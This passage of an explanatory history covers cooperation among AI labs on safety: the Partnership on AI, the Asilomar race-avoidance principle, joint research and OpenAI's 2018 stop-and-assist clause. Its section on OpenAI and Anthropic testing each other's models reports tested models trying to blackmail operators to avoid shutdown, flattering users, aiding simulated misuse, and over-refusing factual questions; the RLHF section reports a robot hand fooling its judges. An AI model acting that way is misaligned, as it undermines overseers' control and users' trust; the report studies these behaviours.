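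The founders also said that they did not intend the Partnership to lobby governments, though each company could still lobby on its own. This may have reassured people who feared that the Partnership would be a front for the industry. But the Partnership also gave up the most obvious way to make a voluntary standard binding, and the nuclear industry's example suggests that a regulator's backing matters a good deal.

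### AGI and the race

The founders left AGI almost entirely out of their public documents. The Times article contrasted the existential threat depicted in science fiction with the "more tangible issues" under discussion, such as jobs, transport and warfare. In their founding letter, Horvitz and Suleyman listed safety, fairness and the disruption of work among their concerns. They came closest to discussing AGI in a hopeful passage about "the long-term dream of mastering the computational science of intelligence".

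The Partnership had a programme on "safety-critical AI", but it defined the field by examples from healthcare and transportation. Its early web page, preserved as *About Us*, lists about a dozen subjects on which members might develop good practice. One of them is "containment", a word that people who worried about AGI used for keeping a powerful system from affecting the outside world.

Racing between companies was even further from the agenda. On the same page, the Partnership says that its programme on the economy will consider how to ensure that "competition and innovation are encouraged and not stifled". Horvitz told Xconomy that a company with slightly better algorithms wins more attention, and that this pushes the industry to work "harder and better and faster". According to the same article, research on the social effects of AI had fallen behind and the Partnership was supposed to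 help it catch up, but nobody proposed that the companies slow down in the meantime.

The co-chairs knew the subject. In 2009 Horvitz, as president of a scientific society for AI, had organised a study in which researchers assessed how likely superintelligence was. Perhaps they thought that discussing it publicly would do harm. Parloff believed that one of the companies' aims was to calm public fears about AI. He described the fear of runaway superintelligence as irrational or at least premature. A company that shared this view is unlikely to have wanted AGI on the programme.

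People who took AGI seriously welcomed the Partnership anyway. Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote *Racing to the Precipice*, found it "encouraging" that technology leaders would have a place to share good practice and discuss what responsible innovation meant. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh was more enthusiastic in *Partnership on AI* (2016), written for Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. He thought the companies' research leaders were among the people best placed to think about the long term, because they had "unique insights" into where the field would be in ten years. He also raised the safe development of much more advanced AI, which the companies had not. Murray Shanahan, a professor at Imperial College London, based his approval on the small-field assumption, observing that a few large corporations were now the powerhouses of AI.

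None of these endorsements includes a request for an agreement on racing. The endorsers seem to have hoped that people who met regularly to discuss bias and privacy would later find it easier to discuss larger dangers. That hope was reasonable if trust builds on itself, as Askell and colleagues argued, but it depended on the same few labs staying at the centre of the organisation.

### From six companies to more than a hundred members

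The labs did not stay at the centre of the Partnership on AI for long, because it quickly added other kinds of members. In 2017 it announced 22 new members at once, including the Future of Humanity Institute, which had published *Racing to the Precipice*, and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which studies AI's long-term effects. eBay, the consultancy McKinsey, Human Rights Watch and UNICEF were also among the 22. OpenAI had already joined as a nonprofit. By April 2018 the Partnership had more than 50 members, according to Lyons, and over 120 people from them sat in its first working groups.

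The Partnership's broad membership suited its aim of representing everyone affected by AI, but made it less able to help a handful of labs restrain each other. Labs are unlikely to discuss unreleased models or the pace of their research in front of dozens of other organisations, including their customers and critics. The founders had also promised to publish details of all discussions and meetings, according to eWeek.

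Baidu, which runs China's largest search engine, joined the forum on 16 October 2018 as its first Chinese company, when membership had passed 70 (Silicon Republic, *Baidu becomes first Chinese company to join US-led AI ethics group*). It had left by June 2020. Lyons said that Baidu had cited a weaker financial outlook and hoped to return in 2021, according to a passage quoted in Slashdot's *Baidu Breaks Off an AI Alliance Amid Strained US-China Ties* (2020).

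Money is unlikely to be the whole reason Baidu left. Wired's article of the same title (2020) estimated that each for-profit member contributed in the low to middle six figures, while Baidu's revenue in 2019 was $15.4 billion. Even $500,000 would have been about 0.003% of that. Paul Triolo, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, told the magazine that China and AI had become "a hot potato" after Baidu joined. Baidu had been the only Chinese member, so its departure left the Partnership without any Chinese developer. Baidu is not among the partners listed for 2025 either.

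### Access Now resigns

Access Now, an international group that campaigns for human rights online, left the Partnership in October 2020, unhappy with how the forum worked. It had joined about a year earlier, writing in *Artificial intelligence we just became a member of the Partnership on AI* that ethical principles were only a first step and that it wanted binding safeguards and ways to enforce accountability.

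Access Now published its resignation letter on 13 October, giving two main reasons. First, it had not found that the Partnership "influenced or changed the attitude of member companies" or led them to consult campaign groups systematically, and civil society's role was shrinking. Second, the members disagreed so deeply that their joint work was of little use to Access Now. It wanted an outright ban on facial recognition and other technologies that allow mass surveillance, and it recognised that the Partnership would never support one.

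VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change* (2020) reported that Amazon and Microsoft, both founders, were among the world's best-known sellers of facial recognition, while the ACLU and other members were campaigning to ban it. The Partnership had published an explanation of the technology but had taken no position on its use. More than half of its hundred-odd members were nonprofits by then, but the Partnership worked by consensus and could not easily recommend that some of its largest funders stop selling a product. A proposal that the leading labs slow down would have met the same obstacle.

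Lyons replied that changing industry practice takes time, and that the Partnership had been running programmes for only two years. She told VentureBeat that it was already seeing companies make "incremental choices" because of their membership, and that it took positions case by case, where it thought it could do the most good. Her examples are not strong evidence. She mentioned that Facebook and Microsoft had taken part in a contest to detect deepfakes, but taking part doesn't show that they changed their products. She also said that work on fairness had influenced companies, but declined to name them. She and Access Now could both have been right about what they saw, since a company might adjust its practices in private without a campaign group hearing of it.

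### GPT-2 and the question of what to publish

The Partnership came closer to the labs' central decisions when it began to address how AI research should be published. OpenAI had forced the field to confront this question in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a passage in fairly convincing prose. OpenAI withheld the full version because it feared people would use it to produce disinformation and spam. It released a small version immediately, larger ones over the following months, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), in November. OpenAI called this a staged release and intended each stage to give researchers time to look for misuse before the next.

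Researchers disagreed about whether OpenAI was wise to hold back GPT-2. Some thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger for publicity, and that outsiders could not check results from a model they could not examine. Others thought labs needed to practise holding back before they built something truly dangerous. By November OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse. That suggests the critics were right about GPT-2, but it does not settle whether holding it back was worthwhile as practice.

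The episode also showed how little one lab can achieve by waiting. In August 2019, two computer scientists from Brown University published their own replica of the full model, more than two months before OpenAI released the original. They worked from a description alone, which confirmed Karpathy's warning about copying. A lab that delays publication is the only one to lose credit and influence, and the public benefits only as long as everyone else waits too. Publication was therefore a collective action problem, the kind that a forum of labs might be able to solve.

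In 2021 the Partnership, whose members included OpenAI, published recommendations that researchers, heads of research groups, and organisers of conferences and journals consider possible harms before publication. The advice was voluntary and included no agreement among labs to withhold anything.

In the one known case of a lab acting on the recommendations, Meta (formerly Facebook) cited them when it released OPT-175B, a language model about the size of OpenAI's GPT-3, in 2022. *Progress Through Partnership*, the Partnership on AI's timeline of its first decade, records the citation. Meta gave approved researchers access to the full model, and mentioned the recommendations as a reason for publishing its notes on how it had trained it. The recommendations had grown out of an argument about withholding a model, but they favoured openness about research as well as caution, so their best-known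 use, in support of disclosure, was consistent with them. The citation does not show that Meta would otherwise have acted differently, and Joelle Pineau, who led the company's AI research, sat on the Partnership's board that year.

### Incidents, deployment and working conditions

The AI Incident Database, which the Partnership launched in 2020, collects reports of harm or near-harm by AI systems. It is meant to help developers learn from earlier failures before they repeat them, as aircraft designers do. It now holds more than 1,000 reports. The Partnership calls it an essential tool for researchers and developers but does not name a lab that changed a system because of a report in it. The database relies heavily on news coverage and public submissions, so it can record failures that companies would prefer to forget, but it is less likely to include those nobody outside a lab has noticed.

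In 2023 the Partnership published guidance on the safe deployment of foundation models, large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. The recommended precautions depend on how capable a model is and how widely its developer releases it, with the most care recommended for the most capable models. The Partnership was finally offering advice that applied directly to the labs competing to build AGI. By then, four of those labs had already founded their own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum.

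The Partnership has since studied whether developers follow such advice. Its *PAI annual report 2025* (2026) describes a progress report on how companies document the effects of their models after release. The progress report found continuing challenges and has been cited by NIST, the American standards agency. Neither the annual report nor the ten-year timeline names a lab that delayed, restricted or cancelled a model because of the 2023 guidance. Labs may have done so without saying why, and many were writing similar policies for other reasons at the time, so the guidance's effect would be hard to isolate.

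The Partnership has had clearer results in other areas. It reports that in 2022 Google DeepMind adopted its recommendations on "data enrichment", which cover how companies should treat the people who label and check AI training data. In 2024, 16 organisations, including OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok, described how they were applying its framework for AI-generated media. Conversations at its 2019 meeting also helped inspire the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which develops ways to record where an image or video came from.

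These accounts come from the Partnership itself, so they deserve some caution, but they are specific enough to suggest that a forum can change what large companies do. The changes they describe, such as better conditions for data workers or labels on synthetic images, put a lab at relatively little disadvantage in a race to AGI, and a lab can make them without waiting for its rivals.

### The Partnership in its tenth year

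The Partnership remains a small organisation. The figures below, in millions of dollars, come from the returns that ProPublica has collected.

| Year | Revenue | Spending | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 7.5 | 0.8 | 6.6 |
| 2018 | 10.2 | 3.0 | 13.9 |
| 2019 | 6.1 | 7.2 | 12.8 |
| 2020 | 7.7 | 8.5 | 12.0 |
| 2021 | 6.0 | 8.5 | 9.6 |
| 2022 | 6.6 | 8.0 | 8.1 |
| 2023 | 6.5 | 8.0 | 6.6 |
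| 2024 | 9.0 | 8.4 | 7.2 |

The early grants built up a reserve, but the Partnership spent more than it received in each of the next five years and used up about half of that reserve. Income recovered in 2024, the latest year for which the Partnership has filed its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2026). It had fewer than 30 employees that year. Its revenue over all eight years was about $60 million, less than a quarter of what DeepMind spent in 2016 alone, according to the figure Karpathy quoted.

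Companies no longer provide nearly all of the Partnership on AI's money. The Partnership reports that they supplied 53% of its revenue in 2025 and philanthropic donors supplied the other 47%. That should make it easier for the Partnership to criticise a corporate member, although losing its corporate funding would still be crippling.

The Partnership's 2025 list has about 140 partners, including OpenAI, Google, DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Apple. It also includes several groups concerned with advanced AI, such as the Future of Life Institute and the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Anthropic and xAI, Elon Musk's lab, are missing, although Anthropic's chief executive was one of the Partnership's first outside directors. Human Rights Watch and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which both joined in 2017, are also missing. So the forum still includes many of its founding companies,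 but it could not now arrange an agreement among all the leading American labs, let alone one with their Chinese competitors.

The Partnership now works more closely with governments than its founders planned. It held its first policy forum in 2023 and continued the discussion at Britain's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park that year. In 2025 it contributed to the drafting of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which supports a law with penalties. It has also begun to work on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, and has published recommendations on detecting their failures as they happen. This work is closer to the concerns of AGI researchers than most of what the Partnership did in its first years. Its priorities for 2027 to 2031, however, are human connection, well-being, shared prosperity, and trust in the companies that make and supply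 AI.

For its anniversary, the Partnership on AI announced a public hub where organisations will list what they have done to develop AI responsibly, and an annual report on whether those actions have had results. The Partnership says the field now needs "not just commitments, but evidence that they're being kept", which is close to what Access Now wanted in 2020. However, companies will write their own entries for the hub, and none has to take part. The report will therefore be useful only if its working group, which is to include people from outside the membership, can check the companies' claims and is willing to name those that fall short.

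## The Asilomar principle against racing, and joint safety research by rival labs

The founders of the Partnership on AI left racing out of its tenets. A few months later, in January 2017, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) held a conference on beneficial AI at Asilomar in California, which produced 23 principles. People from many of the same companies approved the fifth principle, that developers should cooperate so that competition does not erode safety.

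### Who came, and how they voted

IIIM, an Icelandic research institute whose director attended the Asilomar conference, counted 150 participants. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024), a critical history of the principles, gives a figure of more than 1,000, which is hard to reconcile with the Future of Life Institute's guest list, *Participants & Attendees* (2017). The list includes Sam Altman and Dario Amodei of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg of DeepMind, Alphabet's chairman Eric Schmidt, and Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of Baidu. Facebook, IBM, Microsoft, Amazon and Apple each had at least one employee there.

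According to Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017), a blogger's account of the meeting, some of the lawyers and political scientists worried that two teams equally close to superintelligence would both skip safety testing if the first to finish gained a large advantage. Armstrong and his co-authors had modelled this kind of close race in 2013. The guests discussed regulation within countries and cooperation between them as remedies. But most guests were American or European, and they realised that they had few contacts among Chinese and Russian researchers, so the blogger asked readers for introductions.

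*A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the Future of Life Institute (FLI) drafted the principles in several rounds. The staff first collected opinions from published reports on AI and condensed them into a list. They surveyed the guests before the conference and revised the list heavily. At Asilomar, small groups discussed the wording and sometimes produced several competing versions of one principle. Finally, all the guests said which versions they supported, and FLI kept only those that at least 90% supported.

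If all 150 voted, sixteen objectors were enough to block a proposal. Broad statements could pass easily, but a rule requiring particular labs to do something expensive would have had little chance. Slate Star Codex called most of the principles "generic platitudes", although people at some tables apparently almost came to blows over them.

The signatories included Hassabis, Elon Musk and Jeff Dean, who led Google Brain. *FLI August, 2018 Newsletter* (Kumar, 2018) also claimed endorsements from research leaders at Facebook, Apple and OpenAI. California's legislature endorsed the principles in August 2018. The principles warn against racing, but the assemblyman behind the resolution said the endorsement would help reinforce the state's "competitive edge" in AI.

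### The race avoidance principle

The fifth principle in the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), "Race Avoidance," reads in full: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards."

The Asilomar principle against racing goes further than anything in the Partnership's tenets, because it identifies competition as a threat to safety and calls for more than goodwill. It addresses teams, so it does not mention the investors and parent companies that set their deadlines. It also does not call for anyone to slow down, so two labs could race at full speed and comply as long as both met the relevant safety standards.

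The principle does not specify any standards, and in 2017 developers of advanced AI had not agreed on any. It also does not define active cooperation, or specify who would check for it or what a careful team should do if its rival refuses. In the terms that Askell, Brundage and Hadfield used two years later, the principle calls for cooperation but does not change any of the labs' payoffs. It might still have raised trust a little, since each signatory could see that the others had publicly accepted the aim.

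FLI was aware of these gaps. In *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?* (Conn, 2017), the institute asked several academics about the principle. Susan Craw, a professor of AI, thought it would be hard to police except by people accepting it. The philosopher Patrick Lin suggested that researchers first needed a common culture, which they lacked because they came from so many fields. The article closes with open questions, including how teams could monitor one another without revealing trade secrets.

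Joshua Greene, a Harvard psychologist, told Conn that cutting corners is simply selfish, because a team would only do it if it expected most of the benefits for itself. This does not fit OpenAI's founders very well, because they feared that a DeepMind victory would harm the world. People with that fear can regard haste as a public service, and an appeal to put the common good first will not restrain them if they do.

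The choice of Asilomar recalled a more demanding precedent. In 1974 a committee of biologists called for a halt to research on recombinant DNA, in which scientists splice genetic material from different organisms. About 140 scientists and a few lawyers and journalists met at Asilomar the following February to agree on how to resume the research safely. In 1976, as Blue and Hogan recount, the American National Institutes of Health turned the resulting containment rules into guidelines for the research it funded. Unlike the AI researchers, the biologists already had a pause in force when they met, and soon afterwards had a funder that could withhold money. FLI did call for a six-month pause on training the largest AI models, but not until March 2023.

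Blue and Hogan argue instead that both meetings let experts set the terms of debate before the public or regulators could. They object that FLI invited only selected people and left the principles vague and voluntary. The complaint about who took part is fair, but a wider guest list would not by itself have made the fifth principle easier to enforce.

### A contest for ways to avoid a race

GoodAI, a Prague company trying to build general AI, was founded by Marek Rosa, who had made his money from video games. From January to May 2018, it invited the public to propose ways of dealing with two dangers: that developers would neglect safety to deploy sooner, and that only a few people would share in the benefits.

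*Solving the AI Race finalists* (Rosa, 2018) reported 59 entries and 194 registrations from 41 countries. Judges scored each shortlisted entry on its likely impact, feasibility, ethics, novelty and acceptability to the parties involved. They awarded $3,000 to each of three top entries and $2,000 to each of three runners-up. The $15,000 total was less than a tenth of the yearly salary OpenAI had been offering new recruits.

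GoodAI's *Solving the AI Race* lists six winning titles, which suggest that the thinking was still at an early stage. The top three included a classification of global solutions to AI safety and a theory of international coordination. Only two of the six titles name a particular mechanism, self-regulation by developers and a guild for AI engineers, and both belong to runners-up. The guild was an interesting choice because skilled researchers were scarce and might have had more power over their employers than any outside body did. The judges concluded that no entry offered a complete and robust solution. Rosa said the next round would probably test how well proposals held up.

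Similar ideas came up again in June 2019, when the Foresight Institute, a San Francisco nonprofit, brought together people from OpenAI, DeepMind, Google Brain and the Partnership on AI. In their summary of the discussions, *Artificial General Intelligence*, Duettmann, Karp and colleagues noted that several cooperation projects from an earlier gathering still needed people to run them. They also repeated the institute's 2018 advice to begin with "concrete issues with lower stakes" to set a precedent for harder ones. OpenAI and DeepMind had already started cooperating in this way.

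### Learning from human preferences

Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and four co-authors published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* in June 2017. Christiano and Amodei worked at OpenAI, and Leike, Legg and Miljan Martic worked at DeepMind. Four of the six are on the Asilomar guest list, but the conference may not have brought them together.

The paper deals with a basic problem in reinforcement learning, the method of training a system by rewarding it for doing well. Programmers must usually write a formula for the reward, and for many tasks nobody knows how to. A careless formula can also reward the wrong behaviour. The researchers replaced the formula with human judgement, in three steps that ran continuously:

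1. The system tries to act, and a person sees two clips of its behaviour, each a second or two long, and picks the better one.
2. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict those choices by giving each moment a score.
3. The system trains to get the highest scores from the reward model, and its new behaviour supplies more clips.

If the scores in the two clips add up to R₁ and R₂, the model's predicted probability that the person prefers the first is

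P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

With totals of 2 and 1, for example, the prediction is 73%. Training adjusts the scores until such predictions match the choices people made.

A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour to make. On a set of standard simulated robotics tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match training with the true reward. Results on Atari games were mixed. With human feedback, the system did better than conventional training on the driving game *Enduro* but never got past the first level of *Q\*bert*. OpenAI also described a simulated robot hand that learned to hover between the camera and an object so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. The method therefore trains a system to look good to its judges, which is a serious limitation if they can be fooled.

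Researchers from the two labs published another joint paper in 2018, which added human demonstrations to the comparisons. The combined method beat simple imitation in seven of nine Atari games.

Each lab gave up sole credit and any chance of keeping the technique to itself. That was a small sacrifice at the time, because both labs published most of their research and neither had a product that depended on the method. They also did not have to exchange trained models or business plans. The paper proved far more valuable than it first looked, as OpenAI used a descendant of its method to train ChatGPT in 2022 and competitors trained their assistants in similar ways.

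### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

By 2025 the leading labs sold competing products and published much less about how they built them. But that June and July, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models. Each published its results on 27 August in a report titled *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*.

Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company switched off some of the external safeguards that would otherwise have blocked the tests. Anthropic focused on how models behave in simulated situations designed to elicit misbehavior. OpenAI tested whether models follow the right instructions and resist attempts to get around their rules, and whether they invent facts or deceive.

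| Tester | Where the rival's models did well | Where they did badly |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | o3 behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's own models overall | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped with simulated misuse, including planning attacks and making drugs |
| OpenAI | The Claude models were good at putting a developer's instructions above a user's | They were easier to trick than o3 and o4-mini, and on some factual tests refused up to 70% of questions |

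In Anthropic's simulations, every model tested from both companies at least sometimes tried to blackmail its operator to avoid being shut down, and every model except o3 showed some tendency to flatter users or endorse their delusions.

The comparison between companies is less reliable than the individual failures the tests found. Each lab had developed its tests while working on its own models, so it had probably already fixed some of the weaknesses those tests detect, which gave its models an advantage over its rival's. But a lab can also overlook flaws it never thought to test for, which is the best argument for letting a competitor test its models.

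The testers used the models through the interfaces that paying developers use and could not examine the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. All six models were already on the market, so the exercise could not delay a release. The tests did not include GPT-5, which OpenAI launched three weeks before the reports appeared.

Both companies called the exercise a pilot, and it is unclear whether they repeated it in 2026. By that autumn they had turned to embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a lab and can see much more than a competitor could.

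### Did sharing cost the labs anything?

These cases suggest that labs cooperate when they have little to lose, as the 2019 theory predicts. In the earlier example, a lab had to be 67% sure its rival would cooperate because it stood to lose 4 by cooperating alone. If it had nothing to lose by cooperating alone, cooperation would be the better choice at any level of trust above zero. A joint safety paper is close to this case, so it is weak evidence that the same two labs would trust each other when they had a lot to lose.

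The next example fits this pattern closely. On August 1, 2025, Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, alleging that OpenAI's staff had broken its terms, which forbid using Claude to build competing products. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety testing.

Another joint study from that year required even less of the labs, because none had to expose its own product to a competitor. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind broke through 12 published defences against the misuse of language models, most of them more than 90% of the time.

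The 2017 paper gave every competitor a technique whose commercial importance the labs did not know when they published. The paper is therefore not a real counterexample, and shows only that labs can misjudge how much they lose by sharing. Secrecy might not have protected them for long, because researchers move between labs. Amodei left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic in 2021, and Leike moved from DeepMind to OpenAI that year and to Anthropic in 2024.

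The cross-testing is a better counterexample. Both companies let a direct competitor test products they were selling, with some of the safeguards off, and publish embarrassing findings. Neither could be sure beforehand that it would look better than the other. Each put its reputation at risk, but the risk was limited because both were exposed at the same time and an independent researcher could have found many of the same faults.

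In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations published a position paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives people a chance to notice bad intentions. The paper warns that some training methods could make this reasoning unreadable, and recommends that developers take this into account when deciding how to train a model and whether to release it. A lab that followed the advice might have to give up a faster or cheaper design while its rivals adopted it. The researchers could agree on the recommendation without committing their employers to follow it.

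## What OpenAI's 2018 promise to stop competing said

In its April 2018 charter, a short statement of principles, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that "comes close to building AGI before we do". This went well beyond joint papers or shared tests, and it committed the whole organisation. OpenAI was worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race "without time for adequate safety precautions". It planned to work out the details in "case-by-case agreements", but suggested that it would typically step in once the other project was more likely than not to succeed within two years.

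The stop-and-assist clause is three sentences long, and OpenAI left it out of the new principles it published in 2026, according to Euronews (2026).

Unlike most companies, OpenAI could promise this without abandoning its purpose, because its stated mission was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. It wrote in the charter that it would count the mission as fulfilled if its work helped others achieve this. In the terms of *Racing to the Precipice*, OpenAI was declaring little enmity towards at least some of its rivals.

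### Who wrote the clause, and why

The charter has no named authors. OpenAI described it as a strategy refined over two years with comments from many people inside and outside the lab, and Greg Brockman called it "two years' worth of policy research" in VentureBeat's *OpenAI cofounder Greg Brockman on the transformative potential of artificial general intelligence* (2018). The best lead on the clause's origin is Dario Amodei, who once led OpenAI's safety work. Tech Brew, summarising a New Yorker investigation in April 2026, reported that Amodei's notes from those years show him advocating a "merge and assist" clause. This secondhand account of Amodei's own notes suggests that he argued for the idea, but not that he wrote the text or was alone in wanting it.

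The wording was settled at least a week before publication. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes a draft that Sam Altman sent to Elon Musk on 2 April, in which the clause differs from the published one only in punctuation and a numeral. Musk, who had left the board in February, replied "Sounds fine" within the hour. His calm is a little surprising, since the project most likely to trigger the clause was DeepMind, which he had been warning the others about for two years. He may have assumed that DeepMind would never count as value-aligned. He may also have stopped caring much, because he had written in February that only Tesla could hope to rival Google.

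Brockman explained the purpose of the clause to two congressional subcommittees that June. In *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*, he argued that any AGI project should leave enough time to get safety right, and that labs should act well in advance to avoid "an uncoordinated race". He presented the clause as one such step. He also said that labs with good values should see themselves as in "friendly competition", and that companies and hopefully governments should "come together under one roof in some form" before anyone built such a powerful system. This was more ambitious than the clause, under which one lab would join another while the rest of the field carried on.

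The promise could also have been self-interested. OpenAI had far less money and hardware than Google. A lab that expects to lose the race gives up little by offering to help the winner, and it might gain some say over how the winner behaves. None of the published emails shows anyone at OpenAI reasoning this way.

### Which projects would qualify

OpenAI did not define "value-aligned". The term most naturally means that the other project would have to share the charter's own commitments, mainly to use AGI for everyone's benefit and to avoid unduly concentrating power. The charter does not name anyone to judge this, so OpenAI's leaders and board would have decided. They could have looked at who owned the project, who could overrule its managers, and what it had promised to do with its profits.

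DeepMind would have been a hard case. Brockman and Sutskever had told Musk only seven months earlier that they feared Hassabis, and outsiders could not tell whether DeepMind's ethics board had any power over Google. If the lab that seemed most likely to win could not pass the test, the promise was worth much less than it appeared.

"Safety-conscious" is a lower standard than "safe". A lab can take the dangers seriously, employ good safety researchers and still build something it cannot control. OpenAI would again have been the judge, but with better evidence, because safety researchers publish and the two labs had worked together. Askell and colleagues described a stricter standard in 2019. They wrote that a responsible developer tests its systems during development, assesses their social impact before release, and is willing to delay a release or abandon research that fails to meet a high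 bar. Outsiders can check some of this, but until a lab has to choose, it is hard to know whether it would abandon a promising project.

### How close is close

The suggested trigger puts a number on "comes close", but applying it requires someone to forecast the chance that a rival will build an unprecedented kind of system within two years. OpenAI did not specify whether it would make the estimate itself, accept the rival's, or ask a third party.

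The founders were not reliable forecasters, as Sutskever's prediction about robotics shows. Opinions could also change quickly. Two weeks after the charter came out, Shivon Zilis, who kept Musk informed about OpenAI, wrote that staff were apparently worried AGI would arrive sooner than they had thought, because the lab's system for playing the video game Dota was improving rapidly. Brockman told Congress that it was unwise to be confident either way about whether the coming growth in computing power would be enough for AGI.

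Even if the odds had been estimated perfectly, the clause would often have been triggered early. A project with exactly a 50% chance of succeeding within two years will fail to do so half the time. If its chance of success is the same each year, about 29%, there is a one-in-four chance that it still won't have succeeded after four years. OpenAI would not have been competing during that time, and the charter has no provision for starting again.

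The evidence was also likely to get worse. OpenAI predicted in the same document that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less. If its rivals did the same, each lab would know least about the others when the clause was supposed to apply.

"Before we do" required OpenAI to compare its progress with a rival's, but it could see only its own. The phrase also doesn't settle what happens in a near-tie. Suppose that a rival has a 55% chance of success within two years and OpenAI believes its own chance is 50%. The rival has passed the suggested trigger, but OpenAI could reasonably reply that both are close and nobody is clearly first. In the 2013 model, a near-tie is the most dangerous position. If OpenAI was ahead, the clause required nothing of it. OpenAI did not promise to slow down or to let a trailing lab join it.

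### Stopping, assisting and the agreement in between

In 2018 OpenAI had no commercial products to withdraw. Brockman told Congress that the labs were competing "for talent and prestige", so a minimal version of "stop competing" would have meant no longer poaching researchers or announcing rival breakthroughs. The ordinary reading was stronger, and The Next Web (2018) took OpenAI to mean that it would back off and discontinue its research. The lab OpenAI had promised not to compete with would have had the most reason to check this, since OpenAI could overtake it by claiming to have stopped while training large models in private. That lab would have needed to see how OpenAI was using its computers and what its staff were working on.

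OpenAI later described "start assisting" in two different ways. In March 2019 it wrote that it was willing to merge with a value-aligned organisation. *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a later essay, describes the clause as being about helping other organisations "to advance safety instead of racing with them". A merger would make everything OpenAI had available to the leader, including the people who made models more capable, whereas under the second description OpenAI could send only its safety researchers. A partner might not have wanted everything OpenAI had. DeepMind, for example, had little need of OpenAI's hardware, since OpenAI was still using Google's computers in December 2018, when Altman told Musk that he was working on a deal to move to Microsoft.

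OpenAI could have stopped competing on its own, but the other lab would have had to accept any help. That lab might have refused because it feared leaks or wanted to keep the credit.

The case-by-case agreements were supposed to settle these questions. Leaving the terms open made some sense, because nobody in 2018 could know which lab would be ahead or what it would need. But the two sides would then have had to negotiate control, money, staff and secrecy with perhaps two years left, and under antitrust law, which restricts deals that remove a competitor. The negotiations might have taken most of the time the clause was meant to save.

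### Why the number of labs matters

If OpenAI is three months behind the leader, and the leader can spend only as much extra time on safety as its lead over its nearest rival, the effect of OpenAI's withdrawal depends on who else is in the race.

| Nearest lab to the leader, apart from OpenAI | Leader's margin before OpenAI withdraws | Margin afterwards | Gain from withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 months | No rival left | The leader can take as long as it likes |
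| 12 months behind | 3 months | 12 months | 9 months |
| 4 months behind | 3 months | 4 months | 1 month |
| 2 months behind | 2 months | 2 months | Nothing |

If only two labs are competing, OpenAI's withdrawal removes the other lab's pressure to hurry. If OpenAI is three months behind the leader and a third lab is four months behind, OpenAI's withdrawal gives the leader one more month. If the third lab is only two months behind, it was already the leader's closest rival, so OpenAI's withdrawal gives the leader no extra time.

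Any help from OpenAI would add to this. If its staff could save the leader two months of work, the margin in the third row would grow from three months to six, with two of the three extra months coming from the help. So stopping matters most in a race between two labs, while in a crowded race most of the benefit has to come from assisting. OpenAI offered both, but its stated reason, avoiding a competitive race, relies mainly on stopping.

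The same is true on average in the 2013 model. When the runner-up drops out, the leader's average lead, μ/(n + 1), doubles regardless of the number of teams, but in a large field it starts out very small. If μ is 2, the lead goes from 0.5 to 1 with three teams at the start, and from 0.18 to 0.36 with ten.

OpenAI had around 100 employees in early 2019, and it also could not have forced them to work for a former rival. If a dozen of its best researchers had instead joined the lab four months behind, that alone might have erased the extra month.

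The leader would gain a larger margin if other labs made the same promise. If the lab four months behind also stopped competing, the margin would grow to the leader's lead over the next lab, and so on until no serious competitor remained. But no other leading lab appears to have made a matching promise. OpenAI could therefore expect its promise to remove only itself from the competition, and it could not count on another lab stopping if OpenAI was ahead.

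### The demand to stay at the cutting edge

In the charter's section on technical leadership, which comes after the clause, OpenAI wrote that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because policy work and safety advocacy would not be enough to influence AGI's effect on society. Brockman left this section out when he told Congress that three of the charter's four sections captured the lab's views on safe and responsible development.

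The two commitments are in tension. A lab at the cutting edge is by definition close to the leader, and a close second gives the leader a reason to cut corners. By keeping up, OpenAI would have added to the pressure it offered to remove in the final stage.

OpenAI's decision to compete can reasonably be defended. A lab far behind the leader cannot tell how close the leader is to AGI, has little help to offer, and would not ease competitive pressure by withdrawing, so the promise would have meant almost nothing if OpenAI had not been competitive. Its safety research was also more likely to be useful if it worked with the most advanced systems. But another fast competitor would harm the field every year, while the benefit would come only if a suitable rival got close to AGI first and OpenAI then kept its word. The promise would bring no such benefit if OpenAI achieved its aim of leading the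 field.

### Problems with the promise

The pledge bound only OpenAI. A leading lab that accepted its help would not have promised to slow down, share its technology or admit inspectors. OpenAI could have asked for such terms, but it would have had less to bargain with because it had already announced that it would stop competing. The pledge's vague wording might have helped OpenAI. If a leader refused reasonable precautions, OpenAI could have told it that it was not safety-conscious, and continued to compete. A one-sided promise can also be a sensible first step, since Askell and her co-authors argue that a lab that shows trust tends to receive it.

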